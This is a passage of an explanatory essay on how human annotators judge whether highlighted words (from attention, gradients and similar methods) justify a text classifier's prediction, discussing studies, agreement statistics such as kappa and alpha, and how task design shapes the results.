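# Do the highlighted words justify the prediction? Human judgements, annotator agreement and what they show

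## What are annotators judging when they see highlighted words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "business" or "world" for a news article. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using a very large set of numbers learned from examples. Nobody can read the reason for a label directly from those numbers. A common remedy is to use software that scores every word in the text, highlights the few with the highest scores and displays them beside the label as the apparent grounds for it. To evaluate these highlights, researchers often show them to people, called annotators, and ask whether the highlighted words justify the prediction. Each answer, usually a yes or a no, is a relevance judgement.

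Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, report that a classifier gave its highest weights to "great", "too" and "bad" in a review that reads, in full, "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." If the classifier also output "negative", an annotator shown the review, the three coloured words and the label would have to say whether the words justify the label. "Bad" looks like a reason for it, but "great" looks like a reason for the opposite label, and in context "too bad" is a complaint about the missing home release, which has no bearing on whether the film is good. The annotator's answer depends on what they take the question to be and on what the three words are supposed to stand for.

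### How three words come to be highlighted

Classifiers work on tokens, which are units of text, usually words or parts of words. If we count each word as one token and ignore the full stops, the review has fourteen tokens.

Attention is a component of many neural networks that gives each token a weight and uses the weights to blend all the tokens into one summary of the text. In the classifiers that Vashishth and colleagues tested on film reviews, an earlier stage first turns token i into a vector, which is a list of numbers, written h_i. The network computes a score s_i from that vector, using parameters that it learned in training. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

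α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

To compute the attention weights, the network raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The weight of token i is written α_i. The network multiplies each vector by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum to a final layer, which outputs the label. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes the common assumption that, because the layer explicitly weights its inputs, the heavily weighted words must be the ones that mattered for the model's prediction.

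In an invented example, "great" scores 2.0, "bad" 1.6, "too" 1.2 and the other eleven words 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 4.95, 3.32 and 1 for each of the eleven, which add up to 26.66. Dividing each by the total gives "great" a weight of 0.28, "bad" 0.19, "too" 0.12 and every other word about 0.04.

These weights can't be negative, so they have no direction. A large weight on "great" means its vector makes up a large part of the blend. The final layer determines whether that vector pushes the output towards "positive" or "negative", and the highlight doesn't show that layer. This probably explains the odd trio in the example, since Vashishth and colleagues found that attention in review classifiers tends to favour words relevant to both kinds of sentiment.

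The attention weight on a word also reflects the words around it. Many of these classifiers pass the text through a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in sequence and carries information from one to the next. By the time the network applies attention, the vector for "bad" already contains traces of "too" and "home video". In their overview *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) point out that this makes a token's attention weight imprecise, because part of it goes to the context. The annotator sees only the highlighted word, although the network weighted a vector that also summarised the surrounding words.

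Researchers can score words in other ways. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes for a very small change in a token's numerical input. Erasure is a cruder method that deletes the word, runs the classifier again and records how far the output moves. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several more elaborate methods that people now apply to language models. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour on close variations of one text. SHAP divides the prediction among the words using Shapley values, and the computation this needs grows exponentially with the number of words. Unlike attention, both can give a word a positive or negative score, so a display can show that "great" pushed the prediction one way and "bad" pushed it the other.

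The choice of method matters because different methods rank the words differently. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, the average tau was about 0.44 between attention weights and gradients, and 0.34 between attention weights and erasure scores. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler stage that processes each word separately, the figure for gradients rose to about 0.67, which fits the point about vectors and their context. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or erasure as the truth about a model, and the disagreement matters without that assumption. Two studies could show the same annotators the same review and prediction but highlight different words, because one scored the words by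 attention and the other by gradients.

Finally, the software sorts the words by score and keeps the top k, a number the researchers fix in advance. Vashishth and colleagues set k to three. These words serve as the model's rationale. A rationale is the set of words that a person or a model marks as the evidence for a label.

Selecting a few words to colour discards much of the information in the attention weights. In the invented example, the three coloured words hold 59 per cent of the weight and the eleven plain ones hold the other 41. More can be lost in longer reviews. The IMDB reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 tokens. If attention were spread evenly over a review of that length, any three words would hold less than 2 per cent of the weight. The software would still colour three words, in the same colour it would use if they held nearly all the weight, so an annotator who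 saw only the colours could not tell the two cases apart.

### Three questions under one wording

Vashishth and colleagues asked their annotators to decide whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant for the model's prediction. A careful annotator could interpret that question in at least three ways, and the answer for "great, too, bad" is different under each.

An annotator might ask whether the highlighted words support the label, a question about language that can be answered without a model. For example, "bad" is evidence that a review is negative when read on its own, but hardly so in its sentence here, and "great" is evidence against that label. Someone who goes by the single words might accept the highlighted set because it contains "bad", while someone who reads the whole review would probably reject it.

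Or the annotator might ask whether a person would have used these words. If she were labelling the review herself, she would call it positive and mark "great" but not "too bad". The highlighted words fail this test, mainly because she would never have chosen "negative". Even when the label is right, a word can support it without being one she would have marked. Another review that Vashishth and colleagues quote calls the movie "terrible", the acting "lame" and the writing "so bad". A reader who would have marked only "terrible" can still agree that "lame" supports a negative label.

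Many researchers most want to know whether the model used the highlighted words, but annotators cannot tell this from the text, the colours and the label, because it depends on the model's computation. If the classifier still outputs "negative" after "bad" is deleted, the word was not necessary for that output, however negative it sounds. If the phrase "home video" appeared mostly in hostile reviews in the training data, the classifier could have learned to treat it as a bad sign, and its prediction would then be based on words that no sensible annotator would accept as a justification.

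The readings conflict most plainly when the prediction is wrong. Serrano and Smith hold that a model is still interpretable if it outputs the wrong label along with a true account of what led to it. By that standard, "too" and "bad" could be an excellent highlight for our misread review, since those exact words might well cause a crude classifier to get it wrong. An annotator who thinks this way answers yes, meaning "I can see how it went wrong", while another answers no, meaning "these words do not make the review negative". Neither is mistaken, but the yes-or-no form doesn't record that they were judging different things.

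Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to say whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's prediction. Annotators judge plausibility when they decide whether the highlighted words support the label or whether a person would have chosen them. Whether the model used those words is a question of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in answering it.

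### Why researchers began to ask people

Attention became popular because it improved performance, first in machine translation and then in many other tasks. As a by-product, it produces weights that add up to 1 and look good as a heat map over a sentence. Researchers soon offered these weights as explanations, sometimes explicitly and sometimes just by printing the heat map. Jain and Wallace criticised this practice and admitted in a footnote that one of them had done it himself. As Bibal and colleagues observe, if something a network learns to improve performance could also explain its output, nobody would need a separate tool to explain it.

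Two papers disputed this in 2019. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. For a negative film review in which "waste" had a high weight, they found alternative weights that favoured "was" but left the classifier's output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Serrano and Smith independently removed items in descending order of attention until the label changed, then did the same using an order based on gradients. For ten of their sixteen models with a context-mixing stage, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, separately from the network that computed them, and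 that attention need only be *an* explanation, not the only one. They trained whole models to keep the predictions while changing the attention. They found such models, but on IMDB reviews the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler classifier, which scored 0.70 with them and 0.91 with the ordinary weights on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The question is still open. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report that plain averages of attention weights are unreliable, but that a learned combination of them matches methods that repeatedly delete tokens. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to chosen tokens in small language models and mostly saw no improvement, but they still call the question contested.

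In their reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one is looking for a plausible explanation or a faithful one. If a plausible explanation is enough, the existence of alternative attention weights is no objection, and annotators need to be asked what they find convincing, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

One annotator's "yes" may reflect only personal taste or their own reading of the question, so researchers usually give the same items to more than one annotator. They then report how closely the answers matched, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Vashishth and colleagues had people judge two datasets and found kappas of 0.84 and 0.82.

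## What did the study that reported 0.84 do and find?

Vashishth and colleagues obtained the two kappas in the last experiment of a paper mostly about models. They wanted to know why some researchers had found attention weights useless as explanations while others had found grammatical structure in them. They suspected that the critics had relied too much on text classifiers, which hardly need attention. When they trained an IMDB classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value, its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 90.7 per cent. Models that read a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question about it, lost between 27 and 50 points with the same change. They ran the human evaluation on one task of each kind.

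### Two hundred samples for each task

The single-text task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The paired task came from bAbI, a collection of artificial question-answering exercises. In a made-up example, the passage is "Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden", the question is "Where is Mary?" and the correct answer is "kitchen".

For each task, Vashishth and colleagues randomly drew 100 samples with the model's original attention weights and another 100 with permuted weights. To permute the weights, they shuffled them among the tokens after training and had the network predict again using the shuffled weights. A weight of 0.28 on "great", for example, might move to "of". They then mixed all 200 samples and asked annotators to judge the relevance of the three words with the highest weights in each.

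The permuted samples are a check on the annotators, because someone who accepts any coloured word will accept these as often as the others. They also test the model, since moving the weights to other words ought to change the prediction if the weights are reasons for it. Mixing the samples stopped annotators from identifying the permuted ones by their order, but probably did little more. Anyone who knew the design would recognise a permuted review from highlights on "of", "film" and "then".

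The results combine the relevance judgements with whether the model's prediction was correct. Each row of the table covers 100 samples, and the figures are percentages.

| Task and weights | Correct, words relevant | Correct, words not relevant | Wrong, words relevant | Wrong, words not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB, permuted | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
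| bAbI, original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bAbI, permuted | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

With the original weights, annotators accepted the highlighted words for 84 per cent of the IMDB reviews and 98.5 per cent of the bAbI exercises. With permuted weights they accepted 12 and 22 per cent, so their judgements clearly depended on which words were highlighted. The higher figure for bAbI may come from its short texts. Jain and Wallace give an average length of 8 tokens for the easiest of the three bAbI tasks they used, against 67 and 421 for the other two. Three tokens picked at random from eight have a three-in-eight chance of including any particular word. Vashishth and colleagues also trained models on three bAbI tasks, but do not say which one the annotators judged.

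The models' accuracy followed a different pattern, falling on IMDB from 91 per cent with the original weights to 84 with permuted ones, and on bAbI from 98 to 24. A gap of seven reviews in a hundred could be luck, but permuting had similar effects in the researchers' larger experiments, lowering accuracy by 5.1 points for the IMDB classifiers and by 65 to 69 for the bAbI models. The two falls are not quite comparable, because guessing is right about half the time when there are two labels and much less often when the answer could be any of several words. Even so, the IMDB classifier lost only 7 of its roughly 41 points above guessing.

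Vashishth and colleagues call kappas of 0.84 for IMDB and 0.82 for bAbI near-perfect agreement, citing Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Bibal and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that heavily weighted words can form a plausible explanation. The acceptance rates are better evidence for that than the kappas, because two annotators who rejected all the same words would agree just as well.

### How many annotators, and what did they see?

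Vashishth and colleagues do not report how many annotators they used, but they probably averaged the answers of two. Most of the individual cells in the table end in a half, which neither a single annotator nor a majority vote could produce. Averaging two annotators' answers could, because a sample on which they differed would add half a point to "relevant" and half a point to "not relevant". The number of correct predictions out of 100 samples is still whole in every row (91, 84, 98 and 24), as expected, because whether a prediction is correct does not depend on the annotators.

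Each sample very likely received two judgements, although a larger group of annotators could have shared the work. Three annotators per sample would normally produce thirds, and four would produce quarters as well as halves, but the table contains no quarters. Since the number of correct and wrong predictions is fixed in each row, only eight of the sixteen cells are free to vary. If each of those eight had an even chance of containing a quarter, the chance of seeing none would be 1 in 256. Cohen's kappa is also a statistic for two annotators. A reader can use the averages and the kappas together to estimate roughly how often the two answers differed.

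Other gaps in the account are harder to fill. Vashishth and colleagues do not report:

- who the annotators were, what training they had, or whether they knew what the experiment was for
- what instructions they received, including any definition of "relevant"
- whether the model's prediction, or the correct answer, appeared beside the text
- how the disagreements divided between original and permuted samples, since they give a single kappa for each dataset.

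The missing detail about the display matters most where the model was wrong. With its original weights, the IMDB classifier misclassified nine reviews, and on average the annotators accepted the highlighted words for half of them. One of the nine might have been a favourable review that the model called negative. If the annotators saw the word "negative", accepting the highlight meant that the words accounted for the mistake. If they saw only the review, it probably meant that the words suited a favourable review. The table would count these nearly opposite judgements in the same cell.

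The wording also differs between the question and the results. Annotators judged whether words were relevant for a prediction, but the published figure shows their answers under the heading "Attention Meaningful", and the section title is a question about whether attention weights are "human interpretable". A word can be relevant to a film's rating even if its attention weight means nothing about the model, and Vashishth and colleagues go on to argue that this is the case for IMDB.

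### Attention as a gate

Their argument begins with a short piece of algebra, Proposition 4.1, which holds that attention over a single text works as a gating unit. A gating unit multiplies each part of its input by a number that it computes from that same input, so that more of some parts and less of others gets through. In the classifiers at issue, the network computes each token's score, which softmax then turns into a weight, in two steps:

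1. The network takes the vector h_i for a token and computes u_i = tanh(W h_i + b). It learned W and b in training, and tanh squeezes every number to between -1 and 1.
2. It compares u_i with another learned vector, c, by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The result is the token's score. The vector c is the same for every review.

The researchers take the general form of a gate, f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), from earlier work by Dauphin and colleagues. Here X is the input, ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and σ turns the numbers from g into gate values. The gate becomes attention if f leaves X unchanged, g is the scoring in steps 1 and 2, and softmax replaces σ. The result is α_i h_i, which the attention layer adds up to form its summary.

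The weight therefore depends only on the review itself and on parameters that are the same for all reviews. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. They illustrate this with the review whose top three words were "great", "too" and "bad". It would be strange for "great" and "bad" both to be the model's reasons for one label, but a gate that strengthens any word related to sentiment would pick out both. They also cite as evidence the review that calls a movie "terrible" and its acting "lame", where the prediction stayed the same after the weights had moved to other words. In the table, 74.5 per cent of the permuted IMDB samples combine a correct prediction with words that the annotators judged irrelevant.

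The algebra is correct, but it proves less than they want it to. Replacing σ with softmax matters because softmax weights have a fixed total, so raising one token's weight lowers the others', whereas an ordinary gate can open for one token without closing for another. More importantly, a component can be a gate and still greatly affect the output. If a gate multiplied the vector for "bad" by almost nothing, that vector would drop out of the summary, and anyone trying to explain the prediction would want to know that. Only an experiment can settle whether the output depends on the weights.

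Permuting lowered the single-text models' scores by 4.2 points on average, but for one of the two architectures the drop ranged from 0.7 points on news articles to 10.7 on Yelp reviews, with the same attention formula. The gating argument applies equally to both datasets, so it can't explain the difference. The network's processing before the attention layer probably matters too. Bibal and colleagues cite a study by Tutek and Šnajder, who traced part of the problem to all the input tokens having roughly the same influence on the prediction. If that holds for the IMDB classifier, a summary built mainly from the vector for "of" could still contain most of what the final layer needs.

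### Does a second text make the weights into reasons?

With paired texts, the network's first step becomes u_i = tanh(W₁ h_i + W₂ q), where q is a vector that summarises the other text. In the invented bAbI exercise, if the network attends to the passage, the weight on "kitchen" can depend on whether the question is about Mary or John. Because the weight no longer depends on one text alone, attention no longer reduces to a gate. On bAbI, permuting the weights made the highlighted words look irrelevant and also ruined the answers. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that in paired tasks attention does reflect the reasoning behind the model's output.

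Vashishth and colleagues also trained bAbI models with uniform attention weights from the start, so that the rest of the network could adapt. These models still scored 44 to 50 points lower, so they evidently need attention weights that vary. This partly answers an objection to shuffling that Bibal and colleagues report from Ju and colleagues, who hold that manipulating the weights is meaningless because the network no longer counts as a trained model.

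The top three words are not necessarily the reasons for the answer. If a second text turned attention weights into reasons, the weights should match other measures of importance better on bAbI, which has a second text, than on IMDB. But Jain and Wallace found an average correlation between attention and gradients of about 0.44 on IMDB and only 0.25, -0.02 and 0.24 on the three bAbI tasks. Their models were about 65 per cent accurate on the two harder bAbI tasks, where those of Vashishth and colleagues scored above 90, so the low correlations there may partly reflect poor models. On the easiest task, however, their model answered everything correctly and the correlation was still 0.25.

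In a narrower test, Vashishth and colleagues compared how much the output changed when they removed the most heavily weighted input and when they removed a random one. In paired tasks, removing the top input changed the output substantially more. In single-text tasks, the difference was small even when the two weights were far apart. Both sets of findings could be right, because the top token may matter a great deal while the order of the tokens below it means little. If so, it would be doubtful whether the second and third words of a three-word highlight belong there.

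Translation raises a similar difficulty. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova discuss the argument that text classification may have been the wrong test case, since random attention weights barely affect it, while translation models depend heavily on attention. But they also cite work on translation by Ding and colleagues, in which saliency methods, which score each input by its effect on the output, matched up the words of the two languages better than attention did. So even when a model needs attention to work, another method can be a better guide to its behaviour.

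### Recurrent networks and self-attention

The classifiers in this argument were recurrent networks from 2019 with an attention layer on top. Vashishth and colleagues got a different result for self-attention, in which every token has its own set of weights over all the tokens in the text. They tested BERT, a pretrained model that they adapted to classification, and a Transformer, a network built around self-attention, which they used for translation. When they permuted the weights in one layer after another, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including the kind with a single text. They explain that self-attention computes each weight with respect to another token, so Proposition 4.1 does not apply. They report no relevance judgements for these models.

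Their verdict on film reviews therefore can't be carried over to current language models, which use self-attention. The fall in performance doesn't show that self-attention weights are reasons either, because tokens in these models exchange information through attention, and shuffling it in every layer would do damage whether or not a person could learn anything by reading the weights. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether attention maps are evidence of how such models reason about individual tokens. Dangal and Shakya mostly saw no improvement from changing the attention in language models. They had first confirmed that 16 to 24 per cent of the attention had shifted, so the result can't be explained by the weights having stayed the same.

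## In what ways can people be asked, and does the method change the answer?

Vashishth and colleagues asked people for a yes or no about words that the software had already highlighted. Other researchers asked people to choose between two highlightings, guess the label from the highlighted words alone, mark the important words themselves, or check words that a language model had marked. Researchers often report the results as similar-looking agreement figures, although the annotators did quite different tasks.

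| Task | What the annotator sees | What the annotator does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgement | The text with coloured words, usually a label | Accepts or rejects the words | Accepts anything that fits the label |
| Comparison | The text with two highlightings | Picks the better one | Picks the less bad of two poor ones |
| Forward simulation | The selected words without the full text | Guesses the model's output | Guesses the true label, whatever the model did |
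| Free marking | The text alone | Chooses a label and marks the words behind it | Marks words for a different label from the model's |
| Checking | The text with words that a language model marked | Keeps or corrects the marks | Leaves the model's errors in place |

### Choosing between two highlightings

Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, had people compare the attention of two classifiers. One was an ordinary LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. The vectors an ordinary LSTM produces for different tokens tend to be very similar, and the researchers think this is why its attention weights explain little. The other classifier, the Diversity LSTM, had the same structure but was also trained to make these vectors less alike.

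In one study, annotators judged 200 samples from each of four datasets, seeing the text, two heat maps and two predictions for each sample. They chose which heat map was better overall, which highlighted all the necessary words (completeness), and which highlighted only important words (correctness). Annotators could skip a sample if they were undecided. Three annotators from a group of fifteen computer science graduates judged each sample, and the majority decided.

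On Yelp reviews, annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heat maps to the ordinary LSTM's in 72.3 per cent of choices overall, 64.9 per cent on completeness and 89.5 per cent on correctness. For the same pairs of heat maps, the margin was therefore 30 points on completeness and 79 points on correctness. Punctuation probably explains much of this difference. The ordinary LSTM placed 28.6 per cent of its attention on punctuation marks in the Yelp data, against 3.1 per cent for the Diversity LSTM. Highlighted punctuation counts heavily against a heat map when annotators are looking for unnecessary highlights (correctness), but hardly matters when they are looking for missing ones (completeness).

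A choice between two maps also doesn't show how good either one is on its own. On the easiest bAbI task, the ordinary LSTM won 1 per cent of the overall choices, but Vashishth and colleagues' annotators accepted the top three words from ordinary attention in 98.5 per cent of their bAbI samples. The models differed, and the bAbI tasks may have too, but the results are compatible because a highlighting can contain relevant words and still lose nearly every time to a tidier one. The percentages are also based on majority decisions, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

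### Guessing the label from the words alone

In forward simulation, people see an explanation and guess the model's output. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, described this as communication. A classifier predicts a label, an explainer picks some words from the text as a message, and a "layperson" tries to recover the prediction from the message. They measured the communication success rate:

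CSR = texts on which the guess equals the classifier's prediction / all texts

The formula does not use the true label. In most of Treviso and Martins's experiments the layperson was a simple program that ignored word order, but they also ran the test with people on 200 texts from IMDB and 200 from SNLI. Each SNLI text is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They left out the "neither" pairs because they wanted to compare the results with human highlights, which did not cover the first sentence in those pairs.

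Two annotators worked on each dataset. For the methods that select a fixed number of words, they saw five words for an IMDB review and four for the first sentence of an SNLI pair, shuffled into a cloud. They saw the second SNLI sentence in full. They did not know which method had picked the words, and could tick a box marked "unsure".

| Dataset and source of words | Unsure | Observed agreement | Kappa | Guess matched the classifier |
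|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, attention | 23% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 89.25% |
| IMDB, gradients | 17% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 73.5% |
| SNLI, attention | 25% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 72% |
| SNLI, gradients | 32% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 65.75% |
| SNLI, human highlights | 34% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 83.25% (true label) |

The last row has no classifier to match, because the people who made those highlights were explaining the true label.

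The kappa of 0.81 for attention on IMDB measures agreement on guessed labels, so it isn't directly comparable to the similar 0.84 that Vashishth and colleagues reported. Two annotators agree if they both guess "positive", even if the same word misled them both. Nobody asked them whether the words were relevant. On SNLI, the annotators agreed slightly more often when they saw gradient words than when they saw attention words, although their guesses matched the classifier less often.

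The SNLI results are also hard to interpret because people saw one whole sentence and four words of the other, which was often enough to solve the exercise themselves. With attention words, their guesses matched the true label 82.75 per cent of the time and the classifier's prediction only 72 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the model and labelled every pair correctly would match its prediction whenever it was right, which was 78 per cent of the time on the full SNLI test set. So people can match the model's predictions fairly often without learning much about the model from the words.

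The explainer can also convey the prediction through a code. Treviso and Martins trained one explainer together with a program that acted as the layperson, rewarding the pair for successful communication. The pair could have learned, for instance, to use a comma for every positive review. To discourage this, the researchers banned very common words such as "the" and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's prediction only 20 per cent of the time. On SNLI the program still recovered 93.5 per cent of the predictions from the trained explainer's words, while people recovered 58 per cent and ticked "unsure" for 65 per cent of the texts. But on IMDB the same training produced the best result of any method with people, a success rate of 96.75 per cent from fewer than three words on average. The explainer seems to have picked words with an obvious meaning for film reviews, but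 something closer to a private code for sentence pairs.

### Marking one's own words

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, showed participants nothing from the model. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, people read Yelp restaurant reviews, labelled them positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment. Three people annotated each of 5,000 reviews. The researchers then compared the highlighted words with the attention weights of classifiers they had trained on Yelp reviews.

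The study measured agreement with AUC, the probability that a word the person marked has a higher attention weight than one they left unmarked. Ties count half, so 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On reviews of 50 words, a recurrent network that read the text in both directions scored about 0.69 against individual annotators, and one that read only forwards scored about 0.58. Pairs of people scored about 0.74 against each other. The small gap between 0.69 and 0.74 probably understates how far the network falls short, since a person's marks are all-or-nothing and produce many ties, which graded weights avoid.

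The two-directional network scored 0.79 when the researchers compared its attention weights with the words that all three annotators had marked. Using one person's marks instead changed the score by about ten points, even though the attention weights were the same.

Instructions can also affect which words people mark. In a pilot study by Sen and colleagues, eight people tried two procedures. They agreed on 73 per cent of their selections when they had to read the review and decide on its sentiment before marking any words, and on 69 per cent when they marked words as they read. Eight people are too few to establish a difference of four percentage points, but deciding first also produced fewer marks that contradicted the chosen sentiment, and the researchers adopted that procedure for the main study.

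Free marking causes problems when the person and the model assign different labels. Annotators gave one lukewarm Yelp review all three possible labels. The annotator who called it positive marked "go for it", and the one who called it negative marked "otherwise look elsewhere". Each chose sensible words for their label, and a model would score badly against at least one of them whatever it highlighted.

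*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with human-marked highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. It is only a proxy because the annotators never see which words the model highlighted. If a reader marks "terrible" and the model highlights "awful" in the next sentence, this counts as a miss, though the reader might have accepted "awful" if asked.

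### One review, three verdicts

One of Treviso and Martins's examples is an IMDB review of *The Pallbearer*. The reviewer calls the film "very slow", "nothing brilliant" and "not a highly recommended movie", but thinks one of the actors is good. The classifier correctly labelled the review negative, and its top five attention words were "brilliant", "slow", "nothing", "recommended" and "good".

An annotator who sees these words coloured in the full review, next to the label "negative", would probably say they are relevant. "Good" is a poor choice, but "slow" is a complaint, and in context "brilliant" and "recommended" are part of complaints too.

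In a word cloud, though, the same five words look like praise with one reservation. In the published example, the guesser (probably the program) answered "positive", so the highlight counts as a failure under forward simulation. When a classifier with a slightly different attention formula picked "not" instead of "good", the guess changed to "negative".

For free marking, suppose a reader marks seven words: "not" and "keen", "slow", "nothing" and "brilliant", then "not" and "recommended". Four of the model's five words are among them, which gives a precision of 4/5, or 0.80. They cover four of the reader's seven, a recall of 4/7, or 0.57. F1 combines the two:

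F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.57 / (0.80 + 0.57) ≈ 0.67

The same highlight thus gets a yes from one method, a failure from another and a middling 0.67 from a third. The yes depends on the surrounding sentences, which the guesser never saw, and the 0.67 depends on the reader's habit of marking "not" along with the word it negates.

### Checking words that a language model marked

Marking words by hand is slow, so researchers now sometimes have a language model do it first. For *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) needed rationales to train and test a small network that turns attention patterns into highlights. Two of the three datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CoLA (where the task is to spot ungrammatical sentences), had no rationales, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, marked the training texts.

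Mihaila reports how well two people agreed on the test texts using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. Mihaila writes in the main text that the two people annotated the test sets independently, but in an appendix that they verified rationales the language model had written, for 195 of the 436 SST-2 texts and 51 of the 161 CoLA texts.

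If the appendix is right, both people started from the same marks and would agree wherever neither changed them. Suppose two checkers each change the marks on a random 5 per cent of the words. Both will keep the original mark on 0.95 × 0.95 of the words and both will change it on 0.05 × 0.05, so they will agree on 90.5 per cent of the words, regardless of how good the original marks were.

People who correct a draft may be pulled towards the answers it already contains, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested for it in grammatical annotation, which includes labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their five annotators were students with months of experience. For each of 360 sentences from English learners' essays, one student labelled the words from scratch and a second checked the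 result. Two others each checked the output of a different program. The checkers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

Each checked version then served as an answer key for scoring the two programs. Both scored about 95.5 per cent on parts of speech against the key that began with a person's labels. Each scored about 97.7 per cent against the key made by correcting its own output, with roughly half as many apparent errors. A fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, ranked the versions where they differed. The student preferred the key based on human labels in 64 per cent of the disagreements with one program's key and 57 per cent with the other's, though the second result could be chance. The checkers had evidently accepted labels that they or their colleagues would not have chosen on their own.

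People also seem to agree more when they check existing labels than when they label independently. The checkers accepted 98.24 per cent of the part-of-speech labels that another student had assigned to learners' essays. When Berzak and colleagues had people label newspaper sentences independently, the labels matched 95.65 per cent of the time. The different material is unlikely to explain the gap, because learners' essays contain mistakes and are presumably harder to label than newspaper text. Two people who each changed only 1.76 per cent of the same draft would agree with each other on at least 96.5 per cent of it.

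Checking therefore probably raises agreement on highlighted words as well, although the evidence comes from grammar. A direct test would have one pair of people mark a set of texts from scratch and another pair check a model's marks on the same texts. Mihaila's third dataset can't replace that test. Three people marked words in hateful and offensive posts without a draft and reached an alpha of only 0.46, but people disagree more about what makes a post hateful than about what makes a film review favourable, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the draft. The checkers weren't approving everything, or alpha would have been close to 1 on CoLA too. The 0.84 is best taken as agreement about which of Claude's marks to keep, and two people who marked the sentences themselves might agree less.

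Written arguments can also change people's judgements. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale, with or without arguments written by GPT-4o. An argument against the correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on another. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by about 0.46 on both. But arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings by 0.26 and 0.44, perhaps because arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt it, so people did not always move towards the answer the model argued for. Mihaila's prompts asked Claude for a brief explanation along with the marked words, and anyone who checks the marks with that explanation beside them could be swayed by it as well as by the draft marks.

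Researchers still use checking with much newer models. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, two people audited the judgements of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) on 32 documents. A caveat in the paper is that the auditors saw the model's groupings, so they validated its proposals instead of making their own.

### How many words to colour

The number of highlighted words, k, affects every task in which software selects the words. In yes-or-no judgements, the direction of the effect depends on how the annotator reads the question. Suppose each highlighted word has a 70 per cent chance of being relevant, independently of the others. An annotator who accepts a set if any word is relevant will accept 97 per cent of sets of three and 99.8 per cent of sets of five. An annotator who requires every word to be relevant will accept 34 per cent and 17 per cent. Raising k from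 three to five therefore lowers the agreement between them, even if they judge each word the same way as before.

Treviso and Martins used their program as the guesser and found that, on both IMDB and SNLI, the success rate rose and then fell as k increased. A message that contains the whole text doesn't show which parts the classifier relied on. Given only the second sentence, the program correctly guessed about 74 per cent of SNLI predictions, and adding a single word from the first sentence raised this by at least four points.

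People who choose for themselves how many words to mark will mark more in longer texts. Sen and colleagues' annotators marked 10 to 12 words on average in 50-word reviews and 25 to 27 in 200-word reviews. A fixed k of three would cover at most a third of the words they marked in the short reviews and about a ninth in the long ones.

Mihaila instead set k to the average length of the rationales in each dataset, which gave 3 for SST-2, 9 for the hateful posts and 15 for CoLA. CoLA sentences are mostly short, so colouring 15 tokens often covers nearly the whole sentence. This would explain why twelve established methods scored almost the same on CoLA, with F1 between 0.32 and 0.36 against human-verified rationales, while on SST-2 they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. On CoLA, all twelve did worse than a baseline that marked words at random, which scored 0.39. Mihaila's own network scored 0.47, but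 it could mark fewer than 15 tokens, which may explain part of its lead.

### Labels, mistakes and wording

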